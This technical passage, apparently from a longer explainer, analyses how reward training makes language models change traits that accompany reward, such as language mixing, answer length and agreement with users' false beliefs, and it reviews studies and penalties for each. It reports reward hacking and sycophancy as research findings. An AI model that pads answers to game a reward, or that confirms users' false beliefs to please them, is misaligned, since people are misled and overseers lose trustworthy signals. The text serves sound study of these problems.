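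A consistency reward also works only as well as the program that identifies the language. Wang and colleagues trained another model with a reward for answering in the question's language and a second reward, from a stronger model, for reasoning that matched an English solution. One of its answers to a Thai question was a barely readable mixture of Thai, English and Chinese, but the detector classified it as Thai with almost complete confidence. The amount of English and Chinese in answers that passed the detector could therefore again change without affecting the language reward.

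*DeepSeek-R1* lists poor readability as a separate problem from language mixing. To predict whether reward training will make reasoning less readable, researchers would first need to score many answers to the same question for both readability and correctness. Xie and colleagues made a similar comparison for individual words. Answers containing "verify" scored higher than those without it, and the word became more common during training. The formula would predict this increase if the same difference held within each puzzle. Answers containing "recheck" scored lower, perhaps because the model used the word when its answer was uncertain.

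## Answer length

Language models tend to write longer answers after training with a reward model. Longer answers often score higher, but the higher score may come from something else that accompanies the length, such as more facts.

### Why a correlation can't show what is scored

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that every fact in the reference model's answers takes 20 words. One reward model gives a point per fact and another gives a point per 20 words. Both give the same score to every answer the reference model writes, so the joint distribution of length and reward is the same under both, and so is the tilted policy. Their scores differ only on answers the reference model never writes, such as five facts padded to 200 words, which would earn 5 points from the first and 10 from the second.

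The difference matters in real training, because a network can drift into padding that the reference model rarely produced. If the number of words per fact varied, we could compare answers with the same number of facts. But longer answers may also have better layout or fewer typos, and this comparison can only control for properties that someone thought to measure.

Researchers can isolate the effect of length by rewriting an answer to a new length, keeping its content, and having the reward model score it again. If only the length has changed, any change in the score must come from the length.

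### Rewriting an answer and scoring it again

It is hard to change only an answer's length. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, used GPT-4o to rewrite answers and found that it also made changes they hadn't asked for. In one test, it corrected the typos in a film review while changing the opening word, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. They therefore rewrite each answer twice, first to the other length and then back, and compare the two rewrites. Both contain the same sort of corrections, so the effects of these cancel on average. This only works if GPT-4o makes similar side changes in both directions and those changes affect the score by the same amount whatever the length.

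Reber and colleagues applied this method to several leading reward models. Length had a much smaller effect than the difference in average score between long and short answers had suggested, and they conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of the simpler comparison. They also print the scores of eight randomly chosen answers to everyday questions. The longer version scores 0.019 points higher on average if we compare each original with its first rewrite, but only 0.002 points higher if we compare the two rewrites. The scores range from about 0.08 to 0.17. Eight answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how easily the rewriter's other changes can be mistaken for an effect of length.

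In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the same double rewriting on answers to 100 questions that people had asked chatbots. The models they tested scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no effect, and a version with a list higher in 89.5%. However, the longer versions don't always keep the content fixed. In an example in the paper about the benefits of exercise, the longer version adds jogging, a daily target of 30 minutes and the hormone cortisol. A reward model that scored only information might also score that version higher.

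Mathematics makes it easier to hold the important content constant, because a solution can be lengthened and still reach the same correct result. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a language model expand correct solutions to grade-school problems from an average of 171 words to 477. They then measured how often five reward models scored the correct solution above an incorrect one of ordinary length. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance before the expansion, but usually ranked the correct solution first after it. Several newer models ranked the correct solution first less often after the expansion, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training data that developers had selected to remove a preference for length. The language model rewrote each solution only once, so some of these changes may come from its style.

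In their tests, Skywork-Llama-8B was among the newer models that penalised the expanded solutions, yet its scores had a correlation of +0.27 with length on a broad collection of other answers. The correlation pools answers to different prompts, and the two tests use different kinds of text. But someone who looked only at the correlation would have been misled into thinking that this model rewards length.

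A reward model isn't necessarily wrong to let length affect its scores. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often prefer more detailed answers, and sometimes ask for them. The right correlation between length and reward may therefore not be zero.

### How much reward came from length in early systems

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) published the best-known measurements of length growth in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO and a learned reward model on three tasks: general questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and conversations (RLCD). The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly. On WebGPT, for example, people chose the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs. But the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length, and the trained models wrote longer answers on every task.

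Singhal and colleagues measured how much reward had risen apart from length by sorting answers into buckets 20 tokens wide. They averaged the gains in mean reward within each bucket, giving more weight to buckets with more answers. On WebGPT, this within-length gain was only 2.0% of the total gain in reward.

We can compare these shares with what the formula predicts when reward and length follow bell curves. If σ is the standard deviation of the reward, the tilt raises the average reward by tσ². Among answers of one fixed length, the reward varies less, with a variance of σ²(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between reward and length. The tilt acts on these answers in the same way, so it raises their average reward by tσ²(1 − ρ²). The share of the gain that remains within a fixed length is therefore

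tσ²(1 − ρ²) / tσ² = 1 − ρ²

The rest of the gain, ρ², comes from the move to longer answers, whether the reward model scores length itself or something that accompanies it.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Correlation of length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Predicted share within a fixed length | 48% | 70% | 55% |
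| Observed share | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Observed share, stronger KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

All the observed shares are below the predictions, possibly because the network could learn to write longer answers more easily than to improve them in other ways. Similarly, the small maths models could change format more easily than they could learn to solve new problems.

But this check is rough, and Singhal and colleagues did not make it. Their correlations come from sets of eight answers to the same prompt, while their buckets mix answers to different prompts. If reward rises more steeply with length across prompts than within them, bucketing overstates how much of the gain comes from length. That alone would explain the gap if the slope across the pooled answers were about 1.9 times the slope within prompts on WebGPT, 1.5 times on Stack and 1.6 times on RLCD.

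Another problem is that on WebGPT and Stack, few of the trained model's answers were as short as the original ones, so few length buckets contained many of both. The stronger KL penalty reduced this problem on WebGPT by keeping the average answer to 120 tokens. The within-length share was still only 15.1%, so lack of overlap probably doesn't explain the whole gap there.

The formula is better at predicting the direction of the change. Singhal and colleagues also trained reward models on altered preference data, for example by balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected answers. They report both the correlation and the length of the trained model's answers in 11 cases, including those with the standard reward models. In ten cases, the correlation was positive and answers became longer. In the other, balanced data on Stack, the correlation was −0.09 and the average answer shortened from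 203 tokens to 148.

The sizes of the changes match the correlations less well. A correlation of −0.09 seems too weak to explain such a large drop. On RLCD, a reward model with a correlation of 0.43 led to answers of 112 tokens, while the standard one, with a correlation of 0.67, led to answers of only 94.

### Rewarding nothing but length

Singhal and colleagues then reversed the roles of length and quality. They replaced the reward model with a score that depends only on length and is highest at a target:

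r = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The targets were 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. Length is now the rewarded feature, and answer quality is one of many properties the reward ignores. To measure quality, a panel of OpenAI models chose between each trained model's answers and the starting model's, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
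| Learned reward model | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length reward with KL penalty | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length reward without KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward improved judged quality about as much as the learned reward model did when training included the KL penalty, but the improvement on RLCD nearly disappeared without the penalty. The formula suggests why the penalty helps. Any text of the target length earns full reward, including repetition and padding, and only the penalty discourages a model from producing them. With the penalty, among answers of any given length, the best policy keeps the reference model's mix of content. On WebGPT, the difference between 56% and 53% could be chance, since each figure comes from 500 comparisons and has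 a standard error of about 2 points.

The last row of the table makes it doubtful that the improvement is a correlated shift, with quality rising because longer answers were already better. Choosing the longest of eight answers is best-of-n with length as the reward, so it also leaves the mix of content at each length unchanged. On WebGPT and RLCD, it produced longer answers than the length reward with the KL penalty, but did not clearly improve quality.

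A correlated shift could still explain both results if quality peaked sharply near the target length and fell beyond it. More likely, training changed what the model wrote at a given length as well as how much it wrote. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty pushed the model towards more descriptive answers, because repetitive text would have moved it further from the starting model. The judges could also be biased towards longer answers, but a simple length bias should have favoured the longest of eight answers.

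### Length bias since 2023

Developers have since tried to remove the effect of length from reward models. For R1's helpfulness reward, *DeepSeek-R1* describes building a set of preference pairs in which the chosen and rejected answers had comparable lengths. Fein and colleagues drew 64 answers to each of 512 prompts and found that the size of the correlation between length and reward within a prompt averaged 0.10 across their five reward models. This average ignores signs, so it covers both models that reward length and models that penalise it. By the bell-curve formula, a correlation of 0.10 would move average length by 0.2 standard deviations at a divergence of 2 nats, while the correlation of 0.72 on WebGPT would move it by 1.4.

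Length bias also appears in reward models that score each step of a solution separately. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that these models give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same. *CoLD* (2025) attributes this to wordy phrasing as well as the number of tokens, so it corrects the score using a length penalty and a learned estimate of how much of the score comes from style.

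Correcting for length can change other traits. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO and a recent reward model. In some runs, they subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. The penalty shortened answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. In runs without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed.

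Lamparth and colleagues describe this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. A correlated shift would explain the rise in confidence more simply. Phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" lengthen an answer, so shorter answers may already have contained fewer of them. Penalising length would then make confident answers more common, even if nothing rewarded confidence.

The reward model may also contribute, because Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models preferred direct answers to hedged ones, even when both were wrong. But that preference didn't raise confidence when there was no length penalty. Comparing the confidence of the original model's short and long answers to the same question would show how much of the rise the formula can explain.

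Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on removing biases from preference learning and found that none reported the evidence needed to show that its method had removed a bias without creating another or lowering quality. They prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can show this, and recommend measuring several traits in the answers a model gives after training with the corrected reward.

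### Longer reasoning when only correctness counts

Length also grows in reasoning models whose reward has no learned component. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, while its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the growth to the model learning to spend more time thinking, checking its work and trying other approaches.

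The growth in answer length would be a correlated shift if longer answers to the same question were already more often correct. Length and accuracy rose together, but this is weak evidence, as it was for the layout features that grew along with reward. A change in the length limit is more informative. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek raised the maximum from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped. The old limit had in effect penalised very long answers by cutting them off before they gave a result. The jump in accuracy suggests that some of them would have been correct if finished, but it doesn't explain why answers had been growing before the limit was raised.

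Evidence from a smaller model seems to point the other way. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO, its incorrect answers tended to be longer than its correct ones. If this were also true among answers to the same question, the formula would predict shorter answers. But the pattern could also occur because hard questions lead to both longer answers and more mistakes, and that would not affect the optimum.

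A correlated shift can also raise the average answer length for a question only as far as the average length of the starting model's correct answers. DeepSeek repeatedly replaced the reference model, but training in rounds doesn't raise this limit. If R1-Zero's answers ended up longer than the limit on average, training must have done more than reweight the starting model's answers. For instance, the model may have learned to solve problems through long reasoning that it couldn't do at first.

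### Does the training loss favour length?

Another explanation is that the training algorithm itself makes answers longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that GRPO's loss, the quantity that training minimises, divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. Training therefore penalises each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one, so the model tends to make its wrong answers longer. Among correct answers, training reinforces the shorter ones more strongly. The same paper found this division in several open-source versions of PPO, although the original PPO objective doesn't include it.

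Dividing by an answer's length in effect makes length part of what training rewards. Training would otherwise make each answer more or less likely according to r − r̄, its reward minus the group's average, but the division changes this to (r − r̄)/length. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that this makes answers longer on hard questions, because most answers to them are wrong.

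When correct answers are rare, each one gets a larger push, which this argument leaves out. Suppose a model gives eight answers to a hard question, four of 500 tokens and four of 1,000, and one of each length is correct. The average reward is then 0.25.

| Kind of answer | Number | r − r̄ | Push per answer, times 1,000 | Total push, times 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | 1 | +0.75 | +1.50 | +1.50 |
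| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1 | +0.75 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | 3 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 3 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |

The pushes cancel for each length, so long answers don't become more common overall. GRPO also divides every push by the spread of rewards in the group, but this changes them all by the same factor.

The cancellation doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Writing L for length and treating the push as a reward, the weak-tilt approximation makes the change in average length proportional to

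Cov(L, (r − r̄)/L) = −E[L] · Cov(r, 1/L)

This is zero if length and correctness are independent. If longer answers are more often correct, reward usually has a negative covariance with 1/L, so the average length rises, as it would without the division. For small updates, dividing by length changes the size of the shift but usually not its direction.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly concludes that correct and wrong answers roughly balance within a GRPO step and the bias matters little. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm, where correct answers dominate the updates and the model's answers become shorter. This agrees with the calculation, because correct answers alone push the model towards shorter answers. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise states that GRPO favours shorter answers when it trains only on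 correct ones and longer answers when it trains only on wrong ones.

The balance could still fail in a real network, which can't adjust each answer's probability separately. Partway through an answer, a model often can't predict whether the result will be right, so it may not be able to lengthen only its wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) offers some experimental evidence for the bias. It used a simpler fine-tuning method with the same division by length, and found that training on both correct and wrong answers led to longer outputs than training on correct answers alone. But training on correct answers alone should shorten outputs, so this comparison doesn't show that training on both makes them longer than before training.

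Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, drops the division by length. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Dr. GRPO also drops the KL penalty and the division by the spread of rewards. Comparing it with standard GRPO therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the length division.

It is also unclear whether the length division affected R1-Zero. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* suggests that the division may partly explain why the model's answers grew longer, but the objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't divide by length. If DeepSeek's code matched the printed objective, the growth must have had another cause.

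Researchers could tell these explanations apart by tracking the lengths of correct and wrong answers to the same question. In a pure correlated shift, the average length of each kind of answer stays the same while correct answers become more common. The loss bias should make wrong answers longer and correct ones shorter. If the model is learning to reason at greater length, correct answers should become longer too.

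## Agreement with the user, and the cost of holding it constant

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it does. Shapira and colleagues define *sycophancy* as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied, such as this one. They measure it as the average rate of agreement over prompts that contain such a belief. They don't count mistakes that a model would make even if the user expressed no opinion.

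An accurate check of the answer never rewards agreement with a user's false belief, because an answer that confirms it is wrong, so the tilt cannot make sycophancy more common. A reward model might reward such agreement, because it learns from people's choices, and people may like answers that agree with the user.

### Scoring agreement against correction

Shapira and colleagues tested this on questions from SycophancyEval, a collection that adds users' opinions to factual questions from benchmarks such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer and says they aren't sure. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all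 128.

The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The figure was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" challenges.

These reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average on 30–40% of prompts, compared with the half expected by chance if their scores were unrelated to agreement. On most prompts they scored corrections higher, as they should. Some of the 30–40% may be noise. With 64 answers of each kind, the standard error of the gap is about 0.18 standard deviations of the reward, so the sign is unreliable on prompts where the true gap is smaller than that. A few prompts also fit the definition poorly, such as one where the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

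The next test shows that much of the gap is real. Shapira and colleagues split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-n to a different model, which answered without any instruction to agree or correct. As n grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest. Some change was inevitable, because best-of-n always favours whichever kind of answer is more common near the top of the reward ranking. The result is still informative because the gap in one model's instructed answers predicted the direction of change in another model's ordinary answers.

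Shapira and colleagues also compared that second model with a version trained with PPO. The PPO version was more sycophantic over the whole set of prompts. This is harder to connect to the measured gaps, which favoured correction on most prompts. The reference model may already have given few agreeing answers on those prompts, leaving little agreement to remove, while agreement had plenty of room to rise on the rest. The PPO model was also an existing public checkpoint, and the reward used to train it may have differed from the ones they measured.

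Instructions produced the 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, so the even split doesn't show how often a model would agree without being told to. The size of the shift depends on that frequency. Suppose the tilt gives agreeing answers twice the average weight of correcting ones. Agreement would then rise from 50% to 66.7% in a reference model that agrees half the time, but from 2% to 3.9% in one that rarely agrees.

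### How raters' choices produce the gap

The reward model learns from comparisons, so Shapira and colleagues looked for a property of the comparisons that determines the sign of the gap. Two agreeing answers compared with each other can't show whether agreement is better than correction, and neither can two correcting ones. They therefore consider *mixed pairs*, which contain one agreeing answer y₁ and one correcting answer y₀, both drawn from the reference model. If P(y₁ ≻ y₀) is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, the mixed-pair statistic is

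B(x) = E[ log( P(y₁ ≻ y₀) / (1 − P(y₁ ≻ y₀)) ) ]

B(x) is the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that one answer is preferred to another equal the difference between their scores. So if the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, B(x) equals the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting ones.

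Agreement can win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are ordinary, and raters prefer each of these to any correction with probability 60%. The other 10% are absurd, and raters prefer them with probability 1%. Agreement then wins 54% of mixed pairs. But the log-odds are +0.41 for the ordinary answers and −4.60 for the absurd ones, and the weighted average is −0.09 because the absurd answers lose by so much. Counting wins can therefore give the wrong sign for the difference in average reward.

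Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model, and when they don't, the statistic B(x) and the fitted gap can have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B(x) is 0.316 and the fitted gap is −0.066. They also prove that the gap is still positive if B(x) is large enough. If all the probabilities on mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted probabilities are off by 2 percentage points on average, this guarantee requires B(x) to exceed 0.22, which corresponds to raters choosing agreement about 55.5% of the time on every pair.

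Raters may favour agreement because they find it more supportive or less embarrassing for the user, even when they don't share the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may also hold the same false belief as the user and pick the answer they think is right. If so, the bias would be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this way of collecting data produces more sycophantic models than independent rating does, but they have not tested it.

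Either way, the preference depends on the prompt. Raters can favour agreement with users on both sides of a dispute, so balancing the opinions in the data won't remove this preference.

### Does the reward model score agreement itself?

The gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers can be positive even if the reward model doesn't score agreement. Suppose a reference model agrees with a false belief in 30% of its answers, and 80% of the agreeing answers are warm in tone, against 40% of the correcting ones. One reward model gives a point for warmth only, and another gives 0.4 points for agreement only. Both score agreeing answers 0.4 points higher on average, but their effects differ as the tilt gets stronger.

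| Tilt strength t | Agreement when reward is for warmth | Agreement when reward is for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 37.6% | 39.0% |
| 3 | 44.7% | 58.7% |
| 10 | 46.2% | 95.9% |

The first reward model ignores agreement with the user, so agreement can't rise above 46.2%, the share of the reference model's warm answers that agree. Agreement is the feature the second reward model rewards, so it rises towards 100%.

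The experiment with 64 answers of each kind can't distinguish between these. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the two instructions may have changed the answers' style as well as their content, and they did not control for length or sentiment. The instruction to agree also told the model not to admit that the user could be wrong, which probably removed some hedging. Less hedging could by itself raise the score, because Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models preferred direct answers.

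Rewriting the answers, as researchers did to isolate the effect of length, doesn't work well for agreement, because turning agreement with a false belief into correction also turns a wrong answer into a right one. It is easier to keep the answers fixed and change what the user says. If a reward model scores only warmth, its ranking of the answers should not change when the user adds an opinion.

Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which a reward model scored the correct option highest. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and checked how often the reward model preferred the suggestion.

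| Reward model | Prefers the user's wrong answer | Prefers the user's correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

Before the user suggested an answer, none of these models scored the wrong answer above the correct one on these questions, so the user's opinion seems to affect the score directly. The evidence is clearest for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which almost always still ranked the correct answer first when the user suggested it, but usually did not when the user suggested something else. DeBERTa's results are weaker evidence because almost any change to the prompt may alter its ranking. It stopped ranking the correct answer first in about 40% of cases even when the user endorsed that answer.

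Agreement is therefore probably part of the rewarded feature in some reward models and also goes together with other things they score. The covariance identity and the correction that Shapira and colleagues derive from it both give the total shift in both cases.

### A penalty that holds agreement at its old rate

Shapira and colleagues look for the policy closest to the tilted policy, in KL divergence, among those no more sycophantic than the reference model. The training objective falls in proportion to this divergence, as shown in the derivation of the tilted policy, so the closest policy that meets the condition also has the best value of the original objective.

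Their Theorem 6 shows that ordinary training reaches this policy if developers subtract a fixed amount λ from the reward of every agreeing answer. To find λ, let m₁ and m₀ be the average weights exp(t·r) of agreeing and correcting answers in the reference model. The penalty multiplies m₁ by exp(−t·λ), and agreement stays at its old rate when the two averages are equal. Solving for λ gives

λ = (1/t) · log(m₁/m₀)

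If m₁ is no larger than m₀, the tilt doesn't increase agreement and the penalty is zero. The rule therefore sets a ceiling on agreement and doesn't affect prompts where training already makes the model less sycophantic. It also doesn't correct sycophancy in the reference model, so a model that confirmed 30% of false beliefs before training may still confirm 30% afterwards.

The penalty is the same for all agreeing answers, so it cancels within that group, just as the tilt cancels among answers with equal reward. The penalty therefore shifts probability between the agreeing and correcting groups, but the relative probabilities within each group stay as they were in the tilted policy.

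A separate λ for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also describe a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief, which keeps the average rate of agreement unchanged but allows large changes on individual prompts. Suppose a model agrees 30% of the time on each of two prompts, and the tilt multiplies the odds of agreement by 4 on one and by 1/4 on the other. Without a penalty, agreement moves to 63% and 10%. The single penalty that brings the average back to 30% leaves agreement at 53% and 7%.

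### What the penalty costs in the list example

We can apply the same formula to any yes-or-no trait. In the earlier example, correct answers earned 1, and the tilt at t = log 9 raised the share of lists from 46% to 64.3%. Answers with lists had an average weight of 5.87 and those without had 2.78, so the penalty that keeps lists at 46% is

λ = log(5.87/2.78) / log 9 ≈ 0.34 reward units

A correct answer now earns 0.66 if it contains a list and 1 if it doesn't.

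| | Reference model | Tilted policy | Tilted policy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 85.7% | 81.8% |
| Lists among all answers | 46% | 64.3% | 46% |
| Lists among correct answers | 70% | 70% | 52.5% |
| Lists among incorrect answers | 30% | 30% | 16.9% |

The penalty lowers accuracy by 3.9 points because it shifts probability from answers with lists to answers without them. In the tilted policy, 93% of answers with lists are correct, compared with 72% of those without.

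Developers could recover the lost accuracy with a stronger tilt. Raising t from 2.2 to about 2.5, and adjusting λ to keep lists at 46%, returns accuracy to 85.7%. The model's KL divergence from the reference model is then 0.52 nats instead of 0.45. At t = 5, the penalty lowers accuracy only from 99.0% to 98.6%, because nearly all answers of both kinds are correct by then.

The conditional distribution still changes. If lists make up 70% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, and a share q of all answers is correct, the overall share of lists is 0.3 + 0.4q. That equals 46% only when q is 40%, the model's starting accuracy. Any improvement in accuracy must therefore change either the overall frequency of lists or their frequency within at least one of the two groups. With more than two reward levels, some changes in F leave the average of N unchanged. But whenever the change in F would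 move the marginal, developers can't hold both the marginal and the conditional distribution constant.

Without a penalty, the tilted policy keeps the conditional distribution. A penalty, or a bonus like the language-consistency reward for reasoning models, controls the trait's overall frequency (the marginal) but changes the conditional distribution. Which of the two to preserve depends on why the trait matters. Someone who likes how the reference model formats its correct answers would want to keep the conditional distribution, even if lists become more common overall.

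For sycophancy, the marginal rate of agreement usually matters more than the conditional distribution, since each false belief the model confirms can do harm. Changing the conditional distribution may even be desirable. In the reference model, 46% of warm answers agree with the user. When the reward model scores only warmth, the penalty that keeps overall agreement at 30% lowers that share to 38% at t = 1, because warm corrections replace some warm agreement. Warm answers still rise from 52% to 73% of all answers, compared with 75% without the penalty.

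A penalty on one trait can also change others that go with it. Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty, for example, made a model more confident. They also studied eight language models' answers to Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. Other Reddit users had judged these posters to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the post.

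If that link also holds in the trained model, a length penalty should increase agreement, and an agreement penalty should make answers longer. But the length penalty produced no statistically significant change in sycophancy. The link may be weaker in that model, or it may apply to personal advice and not to the kind of agreement measured during training.

### Detecting agreement

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction. They describe it as a theoretical result and leave open how much better it would work than simpler penalties.

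Using it requires prompts known to contain a false belief, and a detector that decides whether each answer agrees with that belief. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model as a judge, training a small classifier, or reading agreement from a model's internal activity. Users often only imply their views, and an answer can endorse a view through what it includes or leaves out, so a detector may struggle to tell a neutral answer from one that mildly endorses the user's view.

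Training would reinforce agreement that the detector misses. Suppose 30% of a reference model's answers agree with the user, 24% explicitly and 6% softly, and the detector catches only the explicit ones. If the tilt doubles the weight of both kinds relative to corrections, agreement rises to 46% without a penalty. A penalty that keeps *detected* agreement at 24% lets soft agreement grow from 6% to 11%, so total agreement still rises to 35%. The penalty removes most of the increase, but the detector would show no increase at all. Total agreement could rise further if the network learned new ways to agree without triggering the detector.

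Penalising all agreement would avoid the need to know which beliefs are false, but it would also make the model less willing to agree with users who are right. Fein and colleagues had a similar problem when they looked for a direction in each reward model's internal activity that represented agreement with the user and deleted it. This method had worked for length and hedging, but they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other losses.

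### Tests of penalties and other rewards

The closest experiment to the proposed correction came before the theory. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activity. They subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward, then used the result to select the best of up to 32 answers from OpenChat-3.5 (best-of-n).

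The model commented on each of 300 poems three times, once with no opinion from the user, once after the user said they really liked the poem, and once after the user said they really disliked it. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. The sycophancy score is how often the comment after praise was more positive than the comment given with no opinion, minus how often the comment after criticism was. As n grew, this difference increased under the ordinary reward and decreased under the penalised one.

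Shapira and colleagues present this result as an empirical validation of their single penalty for all prompts. The experiment shows that a penalty can reverse the direction of the shift under best-of-n, but it is only indirect evidence for their correction. Papadatos and Freedman set the penalty's spread to three quarters of the reward's without aiming for a particular rate of sycophancy, and the rate ended below where it started instead of matching it. They also tested agreement with opinions about poems rather than with false beliefs. They left the effect on other qualities of the answers to future work, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty made those worse.

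Later work has tried other ways to reduce sycophancy. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) trained models to reason in ways that resist pressure from the user, and reports gains in truthfulness of 31.9% to 46.4% over its sycophantic baseline. Asking models to reason step by step without this training often made them more sycophantic. The paper also measures how often models accept valid corrections, which is useful because a model could avoid sycophancy by ignoring users altogether. But its method isn't designed to hold agreement at the reference rate, so the paper doesn't test Theorem 6.

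*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) changes the reward, using a scoring rule called Bayesian Truth Serum. The model writes a group of responses to the same question, each containing an answer and a prediction of how the others will answer. The rule gives higher scores to answers that are more common than the group predicted. Under the paper's assumptions, if the group is large enough, honest responses score higher on average than responses that repeat the user's view.

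If rewards were fixed, this would make honest answers more common under a weak tilt, but under a strong tilt, rare high rewards for sycophancy could make them less common. But the reward depends on the other responses in the group, so it changes as the model changes. The paper therefore says that its theorem ranks expected rewards and doesn't establish where training will end up.

### Setting target frequencies

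Instead of holding a trait at its old frequency, developers can choose a new one. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, look for the distribution closest to a starting model, in KL divergence, among all those that give certain properties the desired frequencies. The solution again multiplies the starting model's probabilities by an exponential:

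p(x) ∝ a(x) · exp( Σᵢ λᵢ·φᵢ(x) )

Here a(x) is the starting model's probability of text x, φᵢ(x) is 1 if the text has property i and 0 otherwise, and the coefficients λᵢ can be positive or negative. The developer chooses the target frequencies and has to find the coefficients that produce them, whereas in a tilt the developer chooses the rewards and these determine the frequencies. Khalifa and colleagues find the coefficients by reversing the forecast from weighted samples, adjusting the coefficients until the weighted frequencies match the targets.

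They applied it to a version of GPT-2 that wrote biographies, only 7.4% of which were about women. To reach a target of 50%, the exact solution multiplies the odds that a biography is about a woman by 12.5, so λ is about 2.5. Within each gender, the mix of professions stays the same as in the starting model, but the overall mix can change.

Finding the coefficients is easier than the next step, which is training a network to learn the new distribution. After training, about 36% of the biographies were about women, so the odds had risen by a factor of about 7.

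Khalifa and colleagues also set several targets at once.

| Property of the biography | Starting model | Target | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Four professions together* | | | |
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |
| *Science and gender together* | | | |
| Science | 1.2% | 100% | 74.7% |
| Woman | 7.4% | 50% | 28.8% |

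The largest shortfalls came where the starting model was furthest from the target. The two frequencies that had to fall, or barely change, ended within 2 points of their targets.

The last two rows are the closest to reward training with a trait held at a chosen level. Requiring every biography to be about a scientist is like an infinitely strong tilt towards one value of F, and the gender target fixes N. When every text has the same value of F, the marginal and conditional distributions of N are identical, so they don't conflict in the exact solution. The developer still has to choose the target share of women, because the starting model's share among scientists may differ from its overall share.

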